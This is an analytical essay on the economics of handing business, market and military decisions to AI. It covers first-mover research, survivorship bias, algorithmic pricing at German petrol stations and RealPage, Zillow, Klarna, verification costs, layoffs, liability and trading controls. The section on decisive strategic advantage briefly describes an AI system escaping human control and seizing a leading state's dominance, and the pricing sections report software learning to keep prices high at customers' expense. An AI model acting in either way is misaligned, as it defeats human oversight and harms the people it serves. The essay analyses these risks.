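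*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed research on companies that enter a market before anyone else. It traced their advantages to technological leadership, control of scarce assets and the cost to customers of switching to a later brand. But latecomers can benefit from the pioneer's spending, wait until it is clearer what customers want, enter when the technology changes, and take advantage of an established company's slowness to adapt.

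A retailer gains little lasting advantage from experience with takeovers, because it makes too few of them and waits too long for the results to learn much. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes a stronger kind of learning, in which AI agents produce data as they work and a firm copies each improvement to all its agents. This works well for refunds and prices, which even a cautious firm delegates early.

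Scarce assets are different, because keeping them requires no learning. If only one good chain of shops is for sale in a region, the retailer that buys it can keep it for good, and a rival that delegates a year later can't buy it. An early delegator could therefore gain a lasting edge from its first takeover, provided it buys the right company. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) warns that pioneers often miss the best opportunities because the market and the technology are still uncertain, and may acquire the wrong resources. A retailer that lets untested software buy early could be permanently stuck with a bad chain.

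### What became of business pioneers

Business schools used to teach that the first company into a market usually wins. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* explains how later research undermined this claim. In 1993, Golder and Tellis used historical records to identify the first companies in various markets. They found that nearly half had failed and were missing from earlier studies, so many of the "pioneers" in those studies were successful followers.

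Studies were also much more likely to report an advantage to going first if they measured market share instead of, say, profit (VanderWerf and Mahon 1997). A pioneer starts with the whole market, so its share is weak evidence of whether going first was profitable. When VanderWerf and Mahon excluded market share and several other questionable features of study design, they found no evidence of an advantage. Boulding and Christen (2003) found that, on average, being first lowered long-run profits.

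Suarez and Lanzolla (2005) concluded that pioneers are more likely to thrive where both the market and the technology change slowly. Consistent with this, a 2016 study of European mobile operators found that the companies that pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. AI is changing much faster than mobile networks did, which suggests that an early delegator would struggle to stay ahead.

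This evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns entering a market rather than changing who makes decisions inside a company. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a first mover, and companies that go first tend to differ from those that follow. Cirik and Makadok (2023) propose comparing a pioneer with an estimate of how the same company would have done if it had waited. Lieberman, who has followed the debate for four decades, says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", but he doubts that anyone can fully settle the question.

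### Lucky gamblers

Boards could overlook the companies that failed after delegating decisions, just as evidence about pioneers can leave out those that failed. Suppose an industry has 64 retailers of equal size. Of these, 32 let software make one large takeover a year, which is equally likely to double the retailer's size or bankrupt it. The other 32 leave takeovers to their boards and grow by 10% a year.

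After four years, two of the 32 delegators will be left on average, each 16 times its original size, while every cautious retailer will be about 1.46 times its original size. The two largest companies will both be delegators, and a board that compared only the survivors would find the delegators about 11 times as large as the cautious retailers. But if the board counted the 30 bankrupt delegators as zero, the average delegator would be no larger than when it started. The software did worse than the boards, and the two leaders are large because they won four even bets in a row.

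Early delegators that got lucky can still hurt companies that held out. A retailer that has grown to 16 times its former size can demand better prices from suppliers or buy a cautious rival. Early delegators could therefore come to dominate an industry without having made good decisions, and other companies might copy them because they mistake luck for good judgment.

The evidence would be even more misleading if all the delegators used the same software. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that copies of the same agent can make correlated mistakes. In the extreme case, the 32 delegators all win or lose together, with a 15 in 16 chance that none survives four years and a 1 in 16 chance that all do. If all of them survived, an observer would see 32 successful companies and no failures, all resulting from a single run of luck.

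A board can avoid this error by listing every company that delegated at the start and finding out what happened to each. This is hard because a bankrupt company rarely publishes an account of which decisions its software made.

### When everyone can buy the same software

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, the management scholar Jay Barney and two co-authors argue that AI can't keep any company ahead for long. They say a lasting advantage must be valuable, unique to one company and hard for others to copy. AI is valuable, but they expect every company to be able to get it. They think private data offers the best protection, but expect even that to weaken as companies need less data to adapt a general model to a particular task.

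*An Economy of AI Agents* is less definite about data. It says that extra data improves predictions less and less, but suggests that agents may keep improving with data long after people would have stopped learning from it. If so, a company with many agents at work could keep its lead over one that buys the same model later.

Barney and his co-authors wrote when GPT-4 and Gemini were new, and they also relied on the claim that AI struggles to go beyond patterns in its training data. That claim may be less true now, but their point about access doesn't depend on it.

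One measure of access is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and the closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average lag at three months.

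Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. But a gap in test scores may matter less at work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have earned Anthropic most of its revenue.

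If rivals couldn't rent the same software, a retailer that makes three takeovers a year could make one before they caught up from a four-month lag, or two if the lag were eight months. But most retailers can rent the leading closed models. The lag matters more if a developer keeps its best model for its own use, because nobody outside could then buy the same advantage.

Equal access doesn't remove the pressure to delegate, however, because a firm that has the software but won't let it make decisions can still fall behind. In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney says that all firms will have to respond to AI and that it will not be a source of competitive advantage. He and Martin Reeves make a similar point about steam engines, electric motors and personal computers, which became so widespread that virtually every business had to adopt them. Imitation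 may therefore end the early delegator's lead by pushing every firm to delegate, including the cautious ones.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence on what happens when some competitors delegate and others don't comes from petrol prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied every petrol station in Germany from January 2016 to December 2018. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. It can follow rivals' prices closely because stations must report each price change to the authorities immediately. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that makers of such software say most customers let it set prices without human intervention.

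No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues counted a station as an adopter if its behaviour changed abruptly in at least two ways within four weeks, such as changing prices more often and responding faster to rivals. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017. Well-run stations might be more likely to buy the software and also to earn more. To reduce this bias, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's head office may subsidise the software for all its stations regardless of their individual circumstances.

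A station's margin is the difference between its retail price and the wholesale cost of the fuel. Where two stations competed and only one adopted, average margins didn't change. Where both adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%. Margins didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode.

The estimates changed as the researchers revised the study, but the pattern held. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on it, report that the later version counted only about 20% of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose by an average of 15%, compared with 9% in the draft. Margins rose by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations if all of them adopted. According to the later version's summary, quoted in Harrington (2024), margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

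After both stations in a market adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to the other's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins began to rise about a year later. Assad and colleagues infer that the software learned that undercutting would be unprofitable because the rival would immediately match the lower price.

In the terms of the two-retailer example, the lone adopter seems to have gained nothing (g is about 0) and the holdout seems to have lost nothing (l is about 0). Both earned more if both adopted, so following a rival was profitable even though the holdout was not falling behind. Nobody kept an edge, and the extra earnings came from drivers.

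The data support this reading only loosely. The result for markets with one adopter is an average over both stations, so it could hide a gain for one and an equal loss for the other. Margins also don't measure how much fuel was sold, so they would miss an adopter that took customers from its rival without earning more per litre. The draft's data end about eighteen months after most stations adopted, so they show how the higher margins began but not how long they lasted.

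### Surviving until the edge fades

Even a temporary lead for an early delegator can force competitors to delegate. If the lead would take three years to fade, a company that can't survive that long without delegating has to delegate too.

Suppose one of the two retailers has delegated its takeovers, and g and l are both 20 a year. The other earns 20 a year if it waits and 25 if it delegates too. Suppose also that the edge disappears after a few years, perhaps because software that only gives advice now finds the same targets. If the second retailer has waited, it now earns 40 a year, because its rival's delegation costs it only 10. If it had delegated, it would still earn 25. Waiting therefore costs it 5 a year while the edge lasts and earns it an extra 15 a year afterwards.

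If each retailer also has to pay its lenders 25 a year, a holdout must cover the missing 5 from its savings.

| How long the edge lasts | Savings a holdout needs to survive | Time after the edge ends before waiting has paid off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | 4 months |
| 3 years | 15 | 1 year |
| 6 years | 30 | 2 years |
| Permanently | No amount is enough | Never |

A retailer with savings of 12 would run out of money about seven months before a three-year edge ended. It would do better to delegate, even though a richer retailer would do better to wait. A lender that knew the edge was temporary could safely lend it the missing 3. But the lender can't judge takeovers any better than the retailer can, and it may see only a company losing to its rival. The early delegator could also end the contest by buying the holdout while its shares are cheap.

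A temporary edge therefore puts the most pressure on companies with heavy debts, impatient owners or close rivals. UCLA Anderson Review reports Lieberman's view that giant companies should probably aim to be fast followers, with the money to move quickly once a pioneer has paid to create the market. Small start-ups, in his view, have little choice but to go first. If the same is true of delegation, small companies would be the first to hand over decisions that nobody can check, and large ones could wait to see the results.

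A holdout can also study the leader's failures, but this helps most with mistakes that show up quickly, such as a payment to a fraudulent seller. By the time the results of the leader's acquisitions are clear, the holdout may have run out of money.

### How innovations spread between states

States go bankrupt or disappear much less often than companies, so a state that falls behind usually has longer to catch up. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the speed at which a military innovation spreads depends on what it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. If the main obstacle is money, other rich states can copy the leader fairly soon. If the force has to change its training, its career paths and its idea of what it is for, the leader keeps its advantage longer, and an established power may lose its position because it can't adapt.

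Owning new equipment isn't enough to keep an edge. Britain's navy built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies became better at using them in large groups as the main force of a fleet. An armed force that copied a rival's AI model could likewise need years to reorganise its command around it. But removing a single approval step takes little reorganisation, so a rival could copy that change almost at once. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that dropping human approval would give a short-lived edge, while building a force that fights well without it would give a longer one.

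Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies many industries can use, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, change the balance of power mainly through how widely a country adopts them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States had more engineers who could bring mechanised production into ordinary factories, and over decades it became the leading economy.

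If AI follows the same pattern, a country a few months behind on the best model could still come out ahead by training more people to use AI well. It could do this without delegating decisions to AI, since using AI for advice also counts as adoption. But Ding's cases are about economic growth over generations, so they don't rule out a quick military victory before wide adoption has time to matter.

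### A decisive strategic advantage

Some writers think AI could produce a lead so large that no rival could ever catch up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A holdout facing such an advantage would have neither the time nor the means to recover.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI systems could improve the software, chips and factories behind the next generation of AI, which would improve them faster still. It quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps growing without an agreement to slow down.

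At that pace, a four-month lead would be worth about three years and four months of ordinary progress. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, but did not gain control over it. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States had few bombs at first and its lead didn't speed up its next invention. The claim of a decisive advantage therefore depends on the leader pulling ahead faster than rivals can copy its advances.

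It also assumes that a lead in AI turns quickly into military power. Rendall and colleagues note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. To overcome a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to find and destroy its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that let nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

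The leader would also need to keep control of its own AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that if a system far more capable than people escaped human control, it could end up in the dominant position the leading state had hoped to hold. A government that gave AI authority over its strategy to gain an edge would risk losing that edge to the AI.

Finally, the claim assumes that the rival doesn't act in time. Unlike a retailer, a state that doesn't expect to catch up can attack the leader first. Rendall and colleagues doubt this is likely for now, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But they think a state might risk nuclear war if it saw clear signs that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

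Fear of a decisive advantage could have some of these effects even if the advantage is impossible. Governments can count a rival's planes and missiles, but they have only imprecise ways to judge its AI, so two states may disagree about which is ahead. Rendall and colleagues warn that in a crisis, even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to attack.

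## Who bears the harm, and whether markets correct it

A company that has to pay for its software's mistakes has a reason to delegate decisions slowly, whatever its rivals do, because even a lasting lead is worth little if the mistakes cost more than the lead earns. The company has much less reason to wait if other people bear those costs.

Losses should push a company to take back a decision it delegated too early if four conditions hold:

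1. The harm falls on the company that delegated.
2. The harm shows soon.
3. The company can tell that the delegated decision caused it.
4. The company survives long enough to change course.

Markets can correct a bad decision to delegate to AI when whoever delegates bears the loss, the loss appears soon, its cause can be traced, and the company can recover. A retailer's refund software meets all four conditions. If it pays out too much, the loss appears in the retailer's accounts the next month, a clerk can trace it to particular refunds, and the retailer can switch the software off. Takeovers meet the conditions much less well, because their results are slow and hard to explain, and one purchase can ruin the company. Even the first condition holds only loosely, because shareholders bear the loss and the chief executive who delegated the decision may have left by then.

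When a delegator goes bankrupt, a better-run company can take its place, so a market can sometimes correct the mistake without the fourth condition. But creditors, staff and customers bear some of the losses, and a state that loses a war can't be replaced in the same way.

### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, ran a service called Zillow Offers that bought homes directly from sellers, renovated them and resold them. The service's profit depended on forecasting what each home would sell for. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

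Zillow then realised that it had paid too much. It cut the stated value of its homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter (Zillow, 2021). The cut equalled about $31,000 for each home it had bought in the same quarter, or roughly 8% of its average selling price.

Most of this harm fell on Zillow, and it showed quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that news of a pause in buying broke on 17 October, when Zillow blamed a labour shortage. On 2 November Zillow announced it would close the service and cut a quarter of its staff, so its employees bore some of the harm too.

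Zillow could afford the mistake. It had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and its website and advertising business earned $130 million before tax that quarter. Its finance chief said it had "more than sufficient liquidity" (Oberoi, *Will Zillow Survive After Leaving the Home-Flipping Business?*). By contrast, outside investors had to rescue Knight Capital, a trading firm, after its faulty software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012.

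The cause is harder to determine. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of home prices, while *Some Simple Economics of AGI* blames a pricing algorithm that systematically overvalued homes. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, the housing economist Ali Wolf said Covid "broke our models". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that Zillow thought the service would need too much capital and earn too little on it. Managers had also chosen to buy three times as many homes as they were selling. From these accounts, a rival couldn't easily tell whether to stop trusting its own software or just buy homes more slowly.

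Losses alone hadn't stopped Zillow before. Its homes business lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020, but Zillow didn't expect consistent profits until the service was large. A company that expects early losses can mistake evidence of bad judgement for the normal cost of growth.

Zillow also had far more results to learn from than a company that buys other companies. Its 9,680 purchases in one quarter are about twelve times the 783 takeovers a retailer would need to detect a five-point advantage. But Zillow bought all these homes in one national market within the same three months, so one misjudgement about where prices were heading affected thousands of purchases. The case supports the idea that markets correct mistakes in medium-sized decisions, whose results appear within months. Zillow's directors, not its software, decided to enter and leave the business.

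### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, gave AI a task that comes early in the cautious order. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Finextra reports that the company's workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year as people left, and that he hoped to reduce it to 2,000, largely through AI.

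In May 2025 he said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial in which people would log in remotely to answer customers. He hoped these remote workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna was hiring through outside firms. He also said that customers should always be able to reach a person.

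The return was only partial. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and still wasn't replacing most employees who left. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reports that Siemiatkowski soon clarified his remarks. ITPro reports that he did not plan to rehire people in large numbers.

Klarna's customers bore the harm first. Klarna suffered only to the extent that they complained, left or thought less of it. The savings also showed up sooner, because a smaller payroll appears in the accounts at once, while a bad answer to a customer may never appear there. Siemiatkowski's explanation leaves open whether the AI answered badly or Klarna had kept too few people for the difficult cases.

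Klarna could change course cheaply because it had never stopped using human agents, and it was in no danger of failing. Semafor's *Klarna on the fight for 'top of wallet'* (2026) reports that the company listed its shares in New York in 2025 and has 29 million users in the United States.

Fortune also cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the expected return. If that is typical, many companies are getting disappointing results, as Klarna did. But the survey figure doesn't show how many of them gave the work back to people.

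### Tenants and RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords shared private lease data with RealPage and that RealPage used the data to help them keep rents high. RealPage denied breaking the law. Landlords could reject its recommendations, but the government alleged that RealPage pressed them to accept.

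If the allegations are right, landlords gained from the harm to tenants and had no losses to learn from. A tenant who thinks the rent is too high can move, but moving doesn't help much if the buildings nearby use the same software. Drivers in Germany were in a similar position where every local petrol station had adopted pricing software.

The pressure to change came from legal action. Tenants began suing in October 2022, after the news organisation ProPublica investigated the software. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the Department of Justice without admitting wrongdoing. That autumn, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay a total of over $141 million to settle tenants' claims.

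The settlement took three years to reach and doesn't return rent-setting to people. Its main restriction is that RealPage may train its models on landlords' private lease data only if the data are at least a year old. The lawsuits were possible only because American law already prohibits competitors from coordinating prices. Customers of the online retailers whose prices rose without any agreement would have no such claim.

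### When checking costs more than it is worth to the company

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu offer a general explanation of why companies might use AI without checking it. They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the available computing power, so it falls as computing power grows. The cost to verify is

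c = w × t ÷ S

where w is the price of an expert's time, t is how long the result takes to appear, and S is the expert's experience. Waiting counts as a cost because whoever approves the decision remains responsible for it until the result is known.

A company automates a task if automation costs less than w. It verifies the result only if checking costs less than the most it is willing to spend, its verification budget. In an invented example, a retailer has w = 100, S = 10 and a verification budget of 50, and t is measured in months. Judging a refund takes a tenth of a month, a window display one month, a stock order two months and a takeover 60 months.

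| Decision | Cost to automate | Cost to automate after computing power doubles | Cost to verify | Result after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 20 | 10 | 1 | Automated and checked, as before |
| Stock order | 60 | 30 | 20 | Automated and checked, as before |
| Window display | 140 | 70 | 10 | Newly automated, and checked |
| Takeover | 180 | 90 | 600 | Newly automated, but not checked |

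Catalini and his co-authors call the last case the "runaway risk zone", where AI is cheap to deploy but expensive to check. More computing power moves takeovers into this zone without making them easier to check. To move them out, the retailer would need a verification budget above 600 or experts with more than twelve times as much experience. Hiring more experienced experts might not help, because pay may rise faster than experience. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience costs twice as much per decision checked.

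Delegating the early decisions can also make them harder to check. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If software does two thirds of the retailer's routine work and nobody practises instead, experience (S) falls from 10 to 3.3. Checking a stock order then costs 60, which is over budget, so the retailer stops checking stock orders.

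Whether the retailer should delegate takeovers without checking them depends on who pays for the mistakes. Suppose computing power grows a further ninefold, so that automating a takeover costs 10, and an unchecked takeover causes an average of 200 more harm than one that people decide. If the retailer bears 40% of that harm, delegating without checking costs it 10 + 80 = 90. Having people decide costs 100, and delegating with checks costs 610, so the retailer delegates without checking, even though the full cost to everyone is 210.

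If the retailer had to bear all the harm, it would return the decision to people, since 100 is less than 210, but it still wouldn't pay for the check. Catalini, Hui and Wu emphasise that liability raises the amount companies will spend on verification, but for decisions that are very expensive to verify, it may mainly make them wait.

The harm that unchecked AI does to others has been called a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks useful until the harm appears. Its size is the amount of AI work, times the share that is too expensive to verify, times the degree to which the AI departs from what people intended. If 40% of 1,000 hours of AI work goes unverified and the AI departs from what people intended by 10%, the equivalent of 40 hours is wasted or harmful. Companies may also underinvest in checking because it produces tools and lessons that competitors can use for free.

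The model organises the argument but isn't evidence that companies behave this way. It takes the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given, and only sketches how markets determine how much companies check. Rivals don't respond to each other's delegation in the core model, so it can't show how much competition adds. It also assumes that the cost of checking rises in proportion to the delay before results appear. Directors can sometimes reject an absurd takeover at once, so this assumption probably exaggerates the cost of catching the worst mistakes.

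Their use of Zillow as an early example is also debatable, because its hidden losses emerged within months and fell mostly on the company itself, which then closed the service. RealPage is a better example of private gain at others' expense, although the alleged harm there came from software doing what its customers wanted.

### Layoffs that shrink every firm's market

A company can suffer serious harm from delegation without bearing the harm it causes others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this might happen when companies replace workers who are also customers.

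In the model, several identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves s, the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI. But it also reduces spending in the market by ℓ, which is the wage multiplied by the share of it that workers spend on the industry's products and by the share of lost income that new jobs or benefits don't replace. Integrating AI gets harder with each additional task, at a rate k.

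Since the N firms share the market equally, a firm that automates a task bears only ℓ/N of the lost spending. It therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whereas the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k. With their illustrative values, a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.30, workers spend half their income in the industry, and 30% of lost income is replaced. Then s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35, and with k = 1 the formulas give these results:

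| Number of firms | Share of tasks each automates | Profit gained from automating, as a share of the most possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 100% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 7 | 65% | 27% |
| Very many | 70% | 0% |

A single firm automates the share that maximizes its profits because it bears all the lost spending. With seven firms, each gains about a quarter of what it could have gained if all had held back, and workers lose nearly half their income. With very many firms, competition eliminates the gain.

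Every firm in the model can foresee that automation will reduce spending, but no firm can prevent this alone. A firm that automates less gives up some of its savings but still bears an equal share of the lost spending that its rivals cause. Better AI makes the problem worse if it also lets a firm produce more, because each firm automates further to take customers from the others and the gains cancel out.

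Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change how much firms automate, because neither changes the gain from automating one more task. Retraining workers and giving them shares in the company would reduce excess automation, and a tax on each automated task, equal to the harm that automating it does to rival firms, would eliminate the excess. With seven firms, the tax would be 0.30 per task, and each firm would automate 35% of its tasks.

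The result depends heavily on how much workers spend in their own industry. If they spent 5% of their income there instead of half, seven firms would automate 69.5% of tasks, slightly more than the best share of 66.5%. The rest of the lost spending would hit other industries, which the model leaves out. The model also assumes a single period, identical firms and, in its basic version, fixed wages and owners who spend nothing in the industry. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the model as identifying a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

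It also models layoffs, not who makes decisions. A retailer might dismiss hundreds of clerks if it delegates refunds, but only a handful of analysts if it delegates takeovers. So this kind of pressure would mostly make firms hurry through the early steps of the cautious order. The same reasoning would apply to takeovers only if they harmed all the firms in another way, for example by unsettling shared lenders.

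### Making the delegator pay

Liability is the most direct way to make companies count the harm they do to others. In the earlier example of two retailers, delegating costs a firm 15 and its rival 10. If the law required the delegator to compensate its rival for the 10, its cost would rise to 25. With g and l both at 20, the payoffs would then change as follows:

| Situation | Without compensation | With compensation |
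|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 | 50 |
| Lone delegator | 55 | 45 |
| Lone holdout | 20 | 30 |
| Both delegate | 25 | 25 |

A firm now earns more by waiting whatever its rival does, so both wait. But without compensation, delegating earns 5 more than waiting, so compensation of 10 deters a firm only if it expects to pay more than half the time. A rival that can't prove what caused its losses, or that would take years to do so, may do little to deter it.

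Liability can make firms pay for the harm they cause and still leave them under pressure to delegate, because it doesn't cover the business that a holdout loses to its rival. The law doesn't normally compensate a company for losing customers to a competitor. If g and l were both 30, a firm would still gain 5 by delegating after paying for all the harm. Both firms would delegate and earn 25 each, though each could have earned 50 if neither had.

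Existing law also leaves gaps. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which will apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People injured by software will be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. But the rules cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help a supplier that lost a contract after a bad takeover, or a tenant whose rent went up.

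Liability is weakest against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose that delegating also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost outsiders 5,000. The average harm to outsiders is 50, far more than the retailer's advantage of 20. But if the retailer owns only 200, it can't lose more than that, so the risk costs it an average of only 2. Its total cost rises from 15 to 17, and it still delegates. The same limit would apply to an AI developer whose agents damaged other organisations' computer systems on a large scale.

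Compulsory insurance could fill this gap. If the retailer had to insure against the full 5,000, a fair premium would be 50 and the retailer would wait. But the premium would deter it only if it were above 5, so the insurer would have to put the chance of disaster above one in 1,000. Nobody has a long enough record of AI takeovers to tell whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies by adding standard clauses drafted by Verisk, an insurance data company. The clauses are optional, and some specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures. An exclusion gives a wealthy company more reason to delay using AI, because it would have to pay for any harm itself. But it also means that victims can claim only against the company's own assets, and that no insurer has a reason to inspect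 how the company uses AI.

Insurers' caution is understandable where many customers use the same software. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance a year of a loss of 100. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and would see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500, so reserves of 2,000 would nearly always be enough. If all the retailers use one model and it fails for all of them at once, the average annual loss is the same, but the insurer needs reserves of 100,000 to cover a year when the model fails.

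Catalini, Hui and Wu expect some AI suppliers to sell guaranteed results, so that customers pay for the outcome and the supplier pays for mistakes. They think this would favour a few large companies with enough money to cover the guarantees. Guarantees could work well for refund decisions, where supplier and customer can agree on what counts as a mistake. For a takeover, they would have to agree years later on whether it had failed and whether the AI was the cause.

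Liability also puts the least pressure on the companies with the strongest reasons to delegate decisions to AI. A heavily indebted retailer may be unable to wait for a rival's advantage to fade, and it has little left to lose in a lawsuit. A richer retailer has more to lose but is also better able to wait.

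## Trading: forced automation held within limits

Liability makes a company pay after the damage is done. A regulator can also limit the damage in advance while still letting software decide. Stock markets are the clearest example. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Competition has since moved nearly all of that work to software. Regulators have left it there, but have limited how much harm the software can do before it is stopped.

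### A race worth £2

Market makers are firms that stand ready to buy and sell a share at any moment. They earn the spread, the small gap between their buying and selling prices. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), high-speed trading firms had taken over this work on most markets by the late 2000s.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains why these firms compete so hard on speed. In an invented example, a market maker offers to sell a share at £10.01. A price in Chicago jumps, and everyone can see that the share is now worth £10.10. The market maker tries to cancel its offer while nine other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange handles their messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling before it sells at a loss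 of 9p a share.

All ten firms had the same information at the same moment, so the winner's only advantage was arriving first. Market makers cover their losses from these races by widening the spread, which investors pay. A firm that buys a faster connection wins more races until its rivals buy one too. The advantage then disappears, and all the firms have spent money on connections. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma.

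Ordinary market records show only the trades that happened, so for years nobody could see who had lost a race to trade, or how many races there were. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this by obtaining the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, including failed attempts to trade. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

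The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something on a screen, at least 20,000 times as long. A market maker that asked a person to approve each price change would lose almost every race.

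The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races add up to roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. An investor who trades £10,000 of shares pays about 50p towards them, and abolishing the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses.

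Automation also made trading much cheaper. Most of the drop in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing to trade millionths of a second faster.

To end the race, Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. Being 10 millionths of a second faster would help only if news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before the auction, which is one time in 10,000. Firms would compete on price instead of speed, although software would still make the decisions. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that the major exchanges had not adopted these auctions, although others had tried related ideas. Regulators let the race continue and tried to limit the accidents it caused.

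### Following one order

The main American rule is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, adopted in November 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The European Union's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), usually called RTS 6.

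Suppose a pension fund's software sends a broker an order to sell 10,000 shares at about $50 each, worth $500,000 in total. The broker's software has to check the order before it reaches the exchange. The limits in this table are invented because both rules let firms choose most of the numbers.

| Check | Limit | Example of an order it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | $20 million for this customer in a day | The 41st order of $500,000 |
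| Price collar | Within 10% of the latest price | A sale at $5 because someone left out a zero |
| Size limit | 100,000 shares | A sale of 1,000,000 shares |
| Duplicate check | Five identical orders a second | The sixth copy |
| Execution throttle (EU) | 200 repeats of one strategy | The 201st, until a named employee switches the system back on |

The American rule also requires a limit on the broker's total exposure, so that many customers' small orders can't add up to a ruinous total. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) puts the financial checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

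European firms must monitor their software while it trades, and alerts must reach staff within five seconds of a problem. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their waiting orders on every exchange. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, the British version of the rules for trading venues, requires exchanges to apply their own price collars and size limits, so an exchange may still reject an order if the firm's own checks fail.

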